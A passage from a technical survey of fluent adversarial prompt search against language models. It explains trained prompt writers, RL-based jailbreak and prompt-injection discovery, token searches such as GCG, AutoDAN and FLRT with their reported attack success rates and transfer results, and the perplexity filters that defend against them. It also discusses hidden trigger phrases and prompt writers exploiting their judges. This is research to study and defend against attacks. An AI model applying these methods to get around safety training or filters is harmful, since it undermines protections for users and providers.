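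Using a smaller weight is equivalent to counting the response more than once. Maximizing $f(t) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(t)$ is the same as maximizing $\ln p(t) + \frac{n}{\lambda}\ln p(y \mid t)$, which gives the most probable prompt under Bayes' rule if the model had produced the same response $n/\lambda$ times in independent tries. For a 12-token prompt and $\lambda = 1$, the response counts 12 times, so the search accepts a much less probable prompt if it makes the response more likely.

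The Bayesian penalty also removes one incentive to repeat tokens, because it is a total rather than an average. In the earlier padding example, the repeated token nearly halves the average cross-entropy but slightly raises the total, from 48 to about 49.3, since even a predictable token has a probability below 1. Among prompts of the same length, though, a repetitive one can still have a lower penalty than a varied one.

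The most probable prompt is usually more predictable than the text people write. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 40 tails. Similarly, the most likely token at each position in a text may have a probability of only 0.3, so ordinary text contains many tokens that were not the most likely choice. A prompt sampled from the posterior is about as predictable as ordinary text. Repeated sampling also produces the different kinds of prompt that lead to a response, in proportion to their probability, instead of a single most probable prompt.

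### Earlier prompt writers

Researchers were training prompt writers before anyone described the task this way. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tried several ways to make one model write questions that would draw harmful replies from another. One of them was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the writer produces prompts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. They added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The standard form of this objective is

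$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \pi}\left[r(t)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the writer, $\pi_0$ the starting model, $r$ the reward, and KL a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best possible writer under this objective produces each prompt with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(t)\,e^{r(t)/\beta}$. If the reward is $\ln p(y \mid t)$ and $\beta$ is 1, this is $\pi_0(t)\,p(y \mid t)$, which is the posterior with the starting model as the prior. The drift penalty is thus a fluency constraint too, provided that the starting model writes fluently.

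Two methods from 2024 changed how the writer learns. AdvPrompter, by Paulus and colleagues, alternates between searching for good prompts among tokens the writer proposes and training the writer on the prompts it finds. Lee and colleagues used generative flow networks, which aim to train a writer that produces each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary RL without a drift penalty would instead put all the probability on the prompts with the highest reward. Lee and colleagues' reward includes the prompt's probability under a reference language model, so it has the same form as the posterior.

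In 2023, Pfau and colleagues pretrained a language model to predict text in reverse order, so it could read a response and continue backward to a prompt. Li and colleagues note that such a model inverts language in general, whereas they wanted to invert a particular target model.

### Training an investigator

Li and colleagues call their writer an investigator. It reads a target response and writes a prompt. In their string tasks, the target model has to produce an exact text. Their objective for an investigator $q$ is

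$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim q}\left[\ln p(y \mid t)\right] + \beta_1 H(q) - \beta_2 H(q, p)$$

The first term is elicitation strength. $H(q)$ is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is higher when they are more varied. $H(q, p)$ is the average negative log probability of its prompts under the target model, so the last term is a fluency penalty. When both weights are 1, the sum equals

$$\ln p(y) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(t \mid y)\big)$$

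and is highest when the investigator's distribution is exactly the posterior. With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the best investigator would write only the most probable prompt, so the entropy term is what makes the difference between sampling and maximizing.

For their main string experiment, they set $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ to 0.1. This $\beta_2$ corresponds to a penalty weight of $0.1n$ (6.4 for a 64-token prompt), which is a tenth of the Bayesian weight. Most of the fluency may come from starting with a pretrained model, which they report also pushes the investigator toward fluent text.

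Training has three stages. The first is supervised, and it uses the fact that generating a response to a prompt is easier than finding a prompt that produces a given response. Li and colleagues took a million passages from web text, had Llama-3.1 8B continue each one, and trained another copy of the model, the investigator, to predict the passage from its continuation. After this stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right topic, but they often fail to produce the exact text.

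The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The investigator writes several prompts for a response, the target model is used to compute the probability of the response after each prompt, and DPO trains the investigator to favor the prompt in each pair that makes the response more likely. DPO also penalizes drift, but Li and colleagues run it in rounds and measure drift from the previous round's investigator, so over many rounds the investigator can move far from its starting point. When they ran too many rounds, performance dropped sharply and the investigator began to write gibberish tokens. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the training data.

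### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a prompt-writing model produces many versions of one prompt and neglects other kinds that would also work. After DPO, some of Li and colleagues' investigator models mostly wrote prompts telling the target model to repeat the desired text. To elicit "over the lazy dog", for example, such a prompt would be "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog", but "The quick brown fox jumps" also works and shows something different about the target model. A fluency penalty does not prevent this, because a prompt that quotes fluent text is also fluent. Thompson and colleagues had to ban the word "dog" from their prompts for a similar reason.

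The posterior objective does little to stop the collapse. Suppose an investigator matches the posterior exactly on one kind of prompt, which accounts for a share $m$ of the probability, and never writes any other kind. Its KL divergence from the full posterior is then $-\ln m$. If repetition accounts for half the probability, writing only repetitive prompts lowers the objective by just 0.69. If repetition accounts for 10%, the loss is 2.3. A small gain in elicitation strength can easily make up for that.

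The third stage therefore penalizes prompts that earlier investigators would have written. It follows an optimization method called Frank-Wolfe. Each round trains a new investigator from the supervised one, with the reward

$$\ln p(y \mid t) - (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,\ln p_{\text{prev}}(t \mid y)$$

where $p_{\text{prev}}$ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. The final writer is a mixture of all of them. With the weights above, the second term has a weight of 0.5, so if earlier investigators would have written one prompt with probability $e^{-20}$ and another with probability $e^{-60}$, the second gets an advantage of 20.

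Li and colleagues ran their tests on 4,096 texts that Llama-3.1 8B wrote to continue web passages. The table shows the log probability of the target text (closer to zero is better) and the entropy of the prompts. "Best" is the strongest of several prompts for the same text.

| Investigator | Average log probability | Best log probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
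| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of rounds 1 to 4 | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO raised the average strength and cut the entropy by more than half. The mixture is weaker than DPO on average but does best when several prompts can be tried, because different kinds of prompt work for different texts. Its entropy equals the average entropy of the four rounds, so this figure seems to leave out the variety between rounds.

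One target text began partway through a sentence about the red panda, starting with the animal's length and weight. The supervised investigator wrote an introduction to the red panda as a zoo attraction. The DPO investigator copied almost the whole target into the prompt. The second round produced a list of names and measurements ending in "Red panda (2-3 ft.", and the third produced a news item about a genetic study that breaks off at a similar point. These last two prompts lead naturally into the target, although the list includes "Congo Red Panda" as a common name for an animal that lives in Asia. A language model's prior can allow such errors because it gives high probability to text that sounds right, whether or not it is true.

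The reward for novelty can also reduce fluency, because earlier investigators would rarely have written gibberish. Only the drift penalty and the starting model counteract this. In a longer run of nine rounds, both fluency and elicitation strength fell in the second round and then slowly recovered.

### Strings and rubrics

Li and colleagues also tested investigators on AdvBench, a standard collection of texts and requests that safety-trained models should refuse. For each item, the investigator wrote 25 prompts, and the researchers kept the one that made the target text most probable. Against Llama-3.1 8B, the investigator succeeded on 2.6% of 574 harmful texts and 42% of 50 harmful requests with the supervised stage alone. After DPO, it succeeded on 98.8% of the texts and 98% of the requests, or 100% of the requests in another evaluation. Li and colleagues list 57% and 56% for GCG, but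 those rates were measured on an older target model and a different selection of items. A separate method, which uses much longer prompts, also reached 100% on the requests.

The investigator's supervised data came from real conversations with chatbots, so it might have learned from attacks that people had written. To check, the researchers repeated the training with synthetic conversations. The success rate against the same target stayed at 100% for the requests.

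On the harmful texts, the third stage raised the entropy from 0.107 in the first round to 1.697 in the fourth, while success stayed above 95%. However, some of the published prompts from later rounds contain misspellings and long runs of repeated words, the same fault that appears in token searches with a fluency penalty.

In the rubric tasks, the response must have a certain property, such as agreement with a common misconception, and a judge model decides whether it does. Li and colleagues train one model to write a response that would satisfy the judge and a second to write a prompt for that response. The split was necessary because training a single model directly on the judge's score did no better than the supervised stage on a test with ordinary conversations. Both had an average log score of −1.13. The two-step version reached −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 of the original prompts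 behind the rubrics.

One misconception was that the color of a red cape angers bulls. The investigator asked what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the target model replied that the cape's color and movement stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. The question is an ordinary one and does not mention the false belief.

With 25 prompts per rubric, the full method elicited 85.2% of 3,600 misconceptions, and the supervised stage alone elicited 81.7%. For 3,804 descriptions of troubled behavior taken from a psychiatric manual, the full method reached 80.7% and the supervised stage alone 75.5%. The supervised stage therefore accounted for most of the success on these two tasks, whereas it reached only 2.6% on harmful texts. A prompt-writing model that has only learned what usually precedes a response does well when ordinary prompts already lead to that response, but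 badly when the target model's training discourages it.

The misconception figure probably includes some false successes. For the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account by someone who had just been bitten, and the target model continued the story. Such a continuation can meet the judge's criteria, but writing fiction about vampires isn't a factual error. Li and colleagues report some exploitation of their judges and say it needs systematic study.

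### When every prompt fails

RL needs some successes to learn from. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of prompts and compares each prompt's reward with the group's average. If every prompt fails, all the rewards are equal and the prompt-writing model learns nothing. Most work since Li and colleagues' paper has dealt with this problem.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of Li and colleagues' team worked, introduced the propensity bound in June 2025. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes RL-trained writers that look for realistic prompts, using the bound as a guide. They found previously unknown behaviors in open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The method draws responses from a second model that shows the behavior readily, then corrects for how unlikely the target model is to give those responses.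 A bound of this kind follows from a standard inequality:

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[S(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\left[\ln S(y) + \ln p(y \mid t) - \ln g(y \mid t)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the judge's score, $p$ is the target model and $g$ is the helper. Suppose the helper's responses all score 1 but are 1,000 times less probable under the target than under the helper. The right side is then −6.9. A different prompt that reduces the factor to 100 raises the right side to −4.6. The writer can learn from that difference even if the target never shows the behavior during training.

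In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) train the writer first against a version of the target that seldom refuses, then against versions closer and closer to the original. They chose prohibited requests for which a writer without RL had never succeeded in thousands of tries, and trained a separate writer for each of 12 combinations of request and target. Direct RL and the propensity bound each succeeded in one combination. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12, with rates ranging from under 1% to 61% of single attempts.

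The methods ranked differently when one writer trained on eight requests together. On 39 unseen requests, writers trained with the propensity bound succeeded 60% of the time against Gemma 4 31B, compared with 44% for the curriculum and 7% for direct RL. Against gpt-oss-120b, the success rates were much closer, at 63%, 54% and 56% respectively. Burzyński and colleagues suggest that a mixed set of requests acts as its own curriculum, because succeeding on easy requests teaches the writer something about hard ones. Each training run cost about $50 for one request and $200 for eight.

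They also varied the drift penalty. Average scores were similar for weights from 0 to 1, but without the penalty, two of three writers ended up with almost no variety. At a weight of 2, two of three never reached the original target. In this test, a moderate penalty preserved variety with little loss of strength.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, applied RL to prompt injection, where text in an email or document makes an AI agent take an action its user did not ask for. To get a signal from failed attempts, they had another model judge whether each new prompt looked more promising than the best one so far. Their prompts had success rates of 58% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best handwritten templates. The reward has no fluency term, so only the drift penalty and the pretrained starting point favor readable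 text. In the main experiments they trained the writer anew for every task, with up to 260 tries, so they lost the advantage of training a writer once and using it on many targets.

Other work changes what the prompt-writing model searches for. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) moves from single prompts to conversations. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user queries that lead a model to break its specification, reasoning that real users are unlikely to type an optimized string.

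*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later catalog from Transluce, lists more than 1,300 patterns of odd behavior in six open models. Transluce used two other approaches to find them: evolving prompts toward a behavior with access to the model's internals, and generating large numbers of prompts to test. In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. ARCA's search for changes of language in GPT-2 had returned mostly broken phrases, but this prompt is ordinary English. Some of the behaviors in the catalog appear in only 1% of responses to a given prompt.

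### Prompts the writer never tries

The main weakness of a trained writer is that it misses prompts that its prior makes very unlikely. Bayes' rule is not to blame for this. Suppose a developer has trained a model to produce an odd sentence whenever a prompt contains a certain meaningless phrase. Let the prior probability of a prompt with that phrase be $10^{-12}$, and let all other prompts together produce the sentence with probability $10^{-15}$. Given the sentence, the posterior probability that the prompt contained the phrase is

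$$\frac{10^{-12} \times 1}{10^{-12} \times 1 + 10^{-15}} \approx 0.999$$

The exact posterior would put almost all its probability on the secret phrase. But a writer learns from the prompts it samples, and it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the phrase even once in a million samples from the prior. It would instead learn to ask the model to repeat the sentence. The calculation leaves out such requests, but they probably work better than anything else the writer tries. The propensity bound and the curriculum make weak prompts easier to tell apart, but neither helps the writer find a phrase it would almost never sample.

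A writer's prior can also exclude fluent prompts. Burzyński and colleagues used a safety-trained chat model as the writer, and under the propensity bound it often still refused to write the prompts after training. Light extra training removed the refusals, but in the setting where they tested this, only one of three runs produced a working prompt.

Token searches such as GCG also try tokens that are improbable in context, so they can find a meaningless phrase if part of it already raises the score. If only the complete phrase has an effect, the gradient may not point toward it either.

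## Effects on attack success and transfer

Researchers who attack safety-trained models usually report the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an optimized prompt makes the model comply when it should refuse. In principle, a fluency constraint cannot raise this rate, because an unconstrained search can also choose any fluent prompt. But actual searches get stuck at local optima, so a constraint might lead them to better prompts. Most of the direct evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024.

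### Three searches on Vicuna-7B

Zhu and colleagues compared GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty, and AutoDAN, which builds a readable prompt from left to right. All three methods ran for the same number of steps and tested the same number of candidates at each step. Each produced a suffix, which is text placed after the request. They optimized each suffix either on 25 AdvBench requests together or on a single request, then tested it on 25 requests not used in the search. The figures are averages over five runs.

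| Search | Suffix perplexity | Success on new requests, 25 training requests | Success on new requests, one training request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 44.0% |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 1,143 | 86.9% | 34.4% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 77.6% |

Without any suffix, Vicuna complied with 4% of the new requests. With 25 training requests, the two searches that considered fluency, AutoDAN and penalized GCG, did 8 to 10 percentage points worse than plain GCG. AutoDAN's suffixes were far more fluent than those of penalized GCG and slightly more successful, so more fluency did not always mean less success.

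With one training request, all three searches succeeded on that request in every run, but AutoDAN's suffixes worked much better on other requests than those from the other two searches.

The way successes were counted makes the smaller differences between methods uncertain. Zhu and colleagues counted a response as a success unless it began with one of a list of stock refusal phrases. They also labeled 200 responses from each of three models by hand. For Vicuna, the phrase list gave a success rate of 97.0%, while the human labels gave 85.8%. This 11-point overcount is larger than an 8-point gap between methods, but smaller than the 34-point gap between AutoDAN and GCG after training on one request. All the labeled responses came from AutoDAN's prompts, so the overcount for GCG may differ.

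### Whether fluent prompts generalize better

Zhu and colleagues conclude that readable prompts are more likely to work on new requests when the search has little training data. This may be because readable suffixes tend to contain instructions that make sense after any request. Many of AutoDAN's suffixes included instructions to use a particular format or setting, though the objective did not specify this.

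If fluency itself were the cause, adding a penalty to GCG should also help. On Vicuna, it lowered success on new requests from 44.0% to 34.4%. The results on other models, again with one training request, were mixed:

| Target model | No suffix | GCG | GCG with a fluency penalty | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 28% | 57.6% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 84% | 88.7% | 58.0% | 82.0% |
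| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 11.7% | 0% | 35.0% |

The results on Guanaco are consistent with the claim, since both fluency-seeking searches beat GCG by about 12 points. The results on Pythia are weak evidence either way, because this model has no safety training and complied with most requests even without a suffix. The penalized suffixes made it less likely to comply than no suffix did.

On Llama-2, where GPT-4 judged the responses, penalized GCG failed even on its training requests, so it had no success to transfer to new ones. AutoDAN's 35.0% comes from the least fluent of three settings, with an average perplexity of 769. The other two settings had perplexities of 197 and 225 and succeeded on 10.4% and 11.3% of new requests, about the same as GCG. In all three settings, AutoDAN's success rate was slightly higher on new requests than on training requests, while GCG's fell from 33.3% on training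 requests to 11.7% on new ones. But GCG's training figure has a standard deviation of 57.7 points, which is what one success in three runs would give.

Penalized GCG is also an imperfect test of the claim, because its suffixes were still less fluent than ordinary user prompts. The results show that lowering perplexity is not enough to make a suffix generalize, but they don't rule out an advantage for readable text. Other differences between AutoDAN and GCG, including suffix length, could explain part of AutoDAN's advantage.

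Unreadable suffixes can generalize well. *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* (Wang and Qi, 2025) changed the objective of a GCG-style search without adding a fluency term. GCG weights every token of the target response equally, while the new objective gives more weight to the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. These tokens mostly concern the response's format rather than its topic. The new objective also discourages refusals.

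Wang and Qi list four of the resulting suffixes, all gibberish and each learned from a single request, which succeeded on 76% to 96% of new requests. They selected these from more than 250 suffixes per model, so the figures are not averages, but they show that fluency is not necessary for generalization. A suffix may generalize because it affects the form of the response regardless of the topic. AutoDAN's readable instructions about format could work for the same reason.

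### Transfer to other models

An attack transfers if a prompt optimized on one model also works on another. Transfer matters most when the attacker cannot access the target model's internals, because GCG and AutoDAN both need gradients. Zhu and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna-7B alone and tested them on Microsoft-hosted 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Model tested | GCG | GCG with a fluency penalty | AutoDAN |
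|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 12.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 5.0% | 29.4% |

Microsoft's content filter stopped some prompts before they reached the models, but it stopped AutoDAN's more often than GCG's, so it doesn't explain AutoDAN's lead. Grading by refusal phrases probably makes all the nonzero success rates too high. In the hand-labeled sample, it gave rates of 73.0% for GPT-3.5 and 23.5% for GPT-4, while human labelers found 56.8% and 10.5%. An error of that size can't account for AutoDAN's advantage on GPT-3.5, but AutoDAN's true success rate on GPT-4 may be less than half the reported one.

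The penalty again had no consistent effect. It lowered GCG's transfer to GPT-3.5 and slightly raised its transfer to GPT-4. The comparison also puts GCG at a disadvantage, because Zou and colleagues optimized their transferable suffixes on several models at once and this comparison did not.

Thompson and Sklar searched for one prompt that would work for ten requests on Llama-2-7B, Phi-3-mini and Vicuna-7B. On new requests, it succeeded 90%, 88% and 90% of the time, respectively. Its success rate on models outside the search ranged from 69% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 12% to 15% on three versions of GPT-4 and 3% on Llama-3-8B.

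Thompson and Sklar reached a 93% success rate when they ran searches directly against Llama-3-8B, so the model was not especially hard to attack. The shared prompt was a poor match for it, even though the prompt worked on three other models from different developers.

They also tested the shared prompt on Llama-2 with parts removed. Without the long run of English words before the request, the prompt worked less often but still succeeded 43% of the time. Without the short, less grammatical text after the request, success fell to 1%, so the more fluent part almost never worked alone.

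Transfer also depends on which model is the source and which is the target. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2, the more strongly safety-trained of two models, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama. Success also depended on the request and the suffix, and some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. An experiment with one source model and two test models, such as AutoDAN's, cannot separate these influences from the effect of fluency.

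### High success at low perplexity

Thompson and Sklar's FLRT has the highest success rates for low-perplexity prompts on these older models. They optimized a separate prompt for each of the 520 requests in AdvBench. On Llama-2-7B, where many earlier methods had performed poorly, 96% of the prompts succeeded, with an average perplexity of 33. The success rate was 99% on Vicuna-7B (average perplexity 13), 93% on Llama-3-8B (33), and 95% on Phi-3-mini (287).

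FLRT found these repetitive prompts without its repetition penalty, so the results do not show that prompts a person could mistake for ordinary writing would succeed as often.

Besides adding a fluency penalty, FLRT uses a different objective from GCG, more kinds of edit and longer prompts, all meant to strengthen the attack. Its results therefore don't show that fluency can be added without weakening the attack. Longer prompts reached better values of the combined objective for strength and fluency, and Thompson and Sklar say that a larger fluency penalty weakens the attack.

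Reported attack success rates for other methods on Llama-2-7B include 56% for GCG, 67% for COLD-Attack, 31% for AutoDAN and 12% for BEAST. These figures come from different papers, so the ranking is weak evidence. The AutoDAN figure, for example, comes from an experiment with about ten training requests, while the FLRT figure covers 520.

The papers also measure perplexity over different text. Thompson and Sklar score the entire user message, which tends to give lower perplexity than scoring only the suffix, as Zhu and colleagues do.

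Computing budgets also differ. An FLRT search took 15 minutes on an H100, a high-end AI processor, and cost less than a dollar. The shared prompt took 15 hours, although most of the improvement came in the first three. BEAST is designed to finish within a minute on one GPU, so its 12% reflects a much smaller budget as well as its way of choosing tokens.

Graders may be the largest source of disagreement. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) labeled 2,000 responses by hand and compared the labels with several judge models' verdicts. A Llama-3-70B judge missed 42% of the responses that people considered successful attacks when given one set of instructions, but 6% when given the researchers' own, which also led to more false alarms. A paper using the first set of instructions could report little more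 than half the success rate that human graders would give.

All these differences affect the reported success rate of GCG on Llama-2-7B, which is 33% in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 36% in that by Boreiko and colleagues, 56% in the list by Thompson and Sklar, and 66% in the tests by Wang and Qi. Since the rate for one method on one model varies by 33 points, a similar gap between two methods in different papers may have nothing to do with the methods.

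### The same attacks under a perplexity limit

Boreiko and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running the same attacks with and without a limit on perplexity. They used the same 300 requests, judge and system prompt throughout, and measured the computation each attack needed. They calculated perplexity from how often pairs of adjacent tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text, so the measure is the same for every target model. An optimized prompt must stay below the limit in every window of eight tokens.

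The researchers tested five attacks on ten models, modifying each attack to search for prompts within the limit. GCG and BEAST search over tokens. PRS changes tokens at random inside a handwritten template and keeps the changes that help. PAIR has one language model rewrite the request repeatedly, and the method by Liu and colleagues recombines handwritten prompts.

| Attack | Average success, no limit | Average success, with limit | Llama-2-7B, no limit | Llama-2-7B, with limit |
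|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% | 82% | 63% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 22% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | 3% | 5% |

On average, the limit reduced the success rates of the two strongest attacks by a few points. The drop was larger on Llama-2-7B, where GCG lost a third of its successes. The attacks designed to produce fluent text were weaker to begin with, but their success rates changed less because most of their prompts were already within the limit.

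The limit is very loose, though, since Boreiko and colleagues set it so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. For PRS on Llama-2-7B, it reduced the prompts' median perplexity under the target model from 784,487 to 56,338, but text at the lower figure is still gibberish. The small average losses in attack success therefore come from making prompts only somewhat less strange, and requiring readable prompts could reduce success much more. With a tighter limit that only 95% of ordinary text would pass, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B.

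The limit also increased the computation that attacks required. On a subset of 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a limit and used a median of $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations. With the limit based on token pairs, it succeeded 62% of the time and needed about 1.5 times as much computation. A limit based on Llama-2's own perplexity gave the same success rate but needed nearly seven times as much, because the search had to run the model to check each candidate's fluency.

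PRS's lead over the other attacks is weak evidence about token search, because its handwritten template may account for most of its success. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the template on Gemma 3 12B, a newer model, with a fixed row of punctuation in place of the optimized text. The score for success on new requests was 72%, compared with 2% for the punctuation alone. Optimizing the text inside the template on one request at a time raised the average score by at most about 6 points.

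### Benchmarks on newer models

The best controlled comparison of search methods on recent models is Ben-Tov and Sharif's 2026 benchmark, built with their TROPT framework. It covers 14 methods and four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. Each method ran on 15 harmful requests with three random starts per model, for 2,520 runs in total.

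All the methods searched for 20 tokens that, when added after the request, would make a given opening of a compliant response as probable as possible. Each run could use up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, about as many as one run of the original GCG uses on these models. For every request and starting point, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by how probable they made the opening, then averaged the ranks.

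Two variants of GCG ranked best. PAL, which chooses its candidates slightly differently, had an average rank of about 3, and MAC, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, averaged about 3.5. GCG itself averaged about 4.5. A difference of 1.48 or more is statistically significant, so PAL's lead over GCG was significant but MAC's was not. HotFlip, which relies on the gradient without testing its candidates, ranked last by a significant margin.

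A version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers had an average rank of about 5, close to GCG's. This fits the finding by Cardoso and colleagues that a token's place on the gradient shortlist is a weak predictor of whether it will help. Most of the search's progress seems to come from testing many candidates.

The ranking was also similar when a judge model scored success (rank correlation 0.90) and on a different task, making a search engine return a planted passage (0.94). With a thirtieth of the computing budget, the correlation with the full-budget ranking was only 0.58, though PAL still came first.

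The benchmark did not test the effect of fluency. No method had a fluency term in its objective, and Ben-Tov and Sharif do not report the perplexity of the prompts. The main restriction on the text was a ban on special tokens and on characters outside the basic set used for English. The methods might rank differently if their prompts also had to be readable.

BEAST and AdvDecoding provide some indirect evidence, because they are the two of the 14 methods that draw their tokens from a language model's predictions. AdvDecoding is a beam search similar to BEAST, but it takes its tokens from a separate model. Both ranked in the lower part of the list. They used less than a tenth of the budget because they stop after writing 20 tokens. With smaller budgets they ranked higher, but still below PAL, its gradient-free version and MAC. So a lack of computing time doesn't fully explain their results,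 and the restriction to likely tokens may have held them back. They may also have done worse because they never revise a token after choosing it.

In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif made eight changes to the MAC attack on Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, and tested how well each suffix generalized to 100 new requests. The largest gains came from using handwritten text, either as a template or as the starting point of the search. Replacing the standard target response with one from a copy of the model that no longer refuses raised the median score by more than half. None of the eight changes added a fluency penalty, although two came from FLRT, which uses one.

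*Claudini* (2026) also compares more than 30 existing methods under a fixed computing budget, again with an objective that has no fluency term.

Other recent work shows that fluent attacks can succeed, but does not measure how much success an attacker gives up for fluency on current models. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes readable suffixes that average 3.16 tokens, compared with 20 for the methods it was tested against. Burzyński and colleagues compared ways of training a prompt writer, but did not include an unconstrained token search on the same requests.

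## What perplexity filters detect

With a strict enough threshold, a perplexity filter catches nearly all the gibberish that unconstrained searches produce. Fluent attack prompts usually pass, whether they come from a search or a person.

### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary prompts. Defenders therefore often collect ordinary prompts, decide what share of them the filter may flag, and pick the threshold that flags that share. Zhu and colleagues accepted a false-alarm rate of 10% on more than 20,000 real user prompts, which put the threshold at 884, seven times the prompts' median perplexity of 126.

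A false-alarm rate of 10% is a problem because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are attacks and the filter catches all of them. At that rate, it also flags 9,990 ordinary prompts, so only about 1 in 100 flagged prompts is an attack. At 0.1%, it flags about 100 ordinary prompts, so about half of the flagged prompts are attacks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a provider could review flagged prompts instead of blocking them.

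Later work uses stricter limits. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) sets the rate at 1% and calls even that high. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) uses 1% and 5%, measured on 735 real user prompts. Since 1% of that sample is about seven prompts, a few unusual ones can move the threshold a lot. Boreiko and colleagues allow only 0.1%.

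Jain and colleagues instead set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so their filter lets all of those requests through. The model's safety training is supposed to make it refuse plain harmful requests, and the filter only has to catch the optimized text that an attacker adds. However, this threshold does not fix the false-alarm rate in advance. On ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the rate averaged 6.3% and ranged from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on which of five models computed the perplexity.

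### Whole prompts and short windows

A filter that scores the whole prompt can miss a short stretch of gibberish in a long, ordinary text. If 90 tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before 10 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole is

$$\exp\left(\frac{90 \ln 20 + 10 \ln 10{,}000}{100}\right) = e^{3.62} \approx 37$$

which is well within the range of normal writing. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter cuts the prompt into chunks of 10 tokens and flags it if any chunk exceeds the threshold. If one chunk lines up with the 10 strange tokens, it scores 10,000. In the worst case a boundary falls in the middle of them, and two neighboring chunks each score about 447, still 12 times the figure for the whole prompt.

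Checking a prompt in windows can raise more false alarms than checking it as a whole. A single rare name or typing error can dominate the average of 10 tokens, and a long prompt contains many windows, each of which can trigger the filter. If 0.1% of ordinary windows exceed the threshold, independently of one another, the filter flags about 1% of ordinary prompts with 10 windows and nearly 10% of those with 100. In Jain and colleagues' test, the windowed filter flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions, while the whole-prompt version flagged 6.3%. The windowed filter's performance also depended heavily on the window length relative to the length of the optimized text. Of the window lengths they tried, 10 tokens worked best on average.

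*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* classifies each token separately. Ordinary text also contains improbable tokens, so the method considers the surrounding tokens and treats several improbable tokens close together as more suspicious than one.

### Gibberish suffixes and ordinary prompts

Jain and colleagues tested both filters against suffixes that GCG produced without a fluency penalty. Across five scoring models, at most 1% of the attack prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one.

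Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, looked more closely at false alarms. They made about 1,400 attack prompts with GCG and used GPT-2 to compare their perplexity with that of about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts scored above 1,000. All of them scored above 200, except some in which the search had not yet changed its starting suffix, a row of exclamation marks. Those scored below 18 because a row of identical marks is easy to predict.

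Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were single words or short phrases, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. An example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows how sensitive perplexity is to spelling. Under GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has 237, but "This film is goodd" has 1,045. The extra letter raises the score far more than reversing the meaning does, and puts a harmless sentence over a threshold of 1,000.

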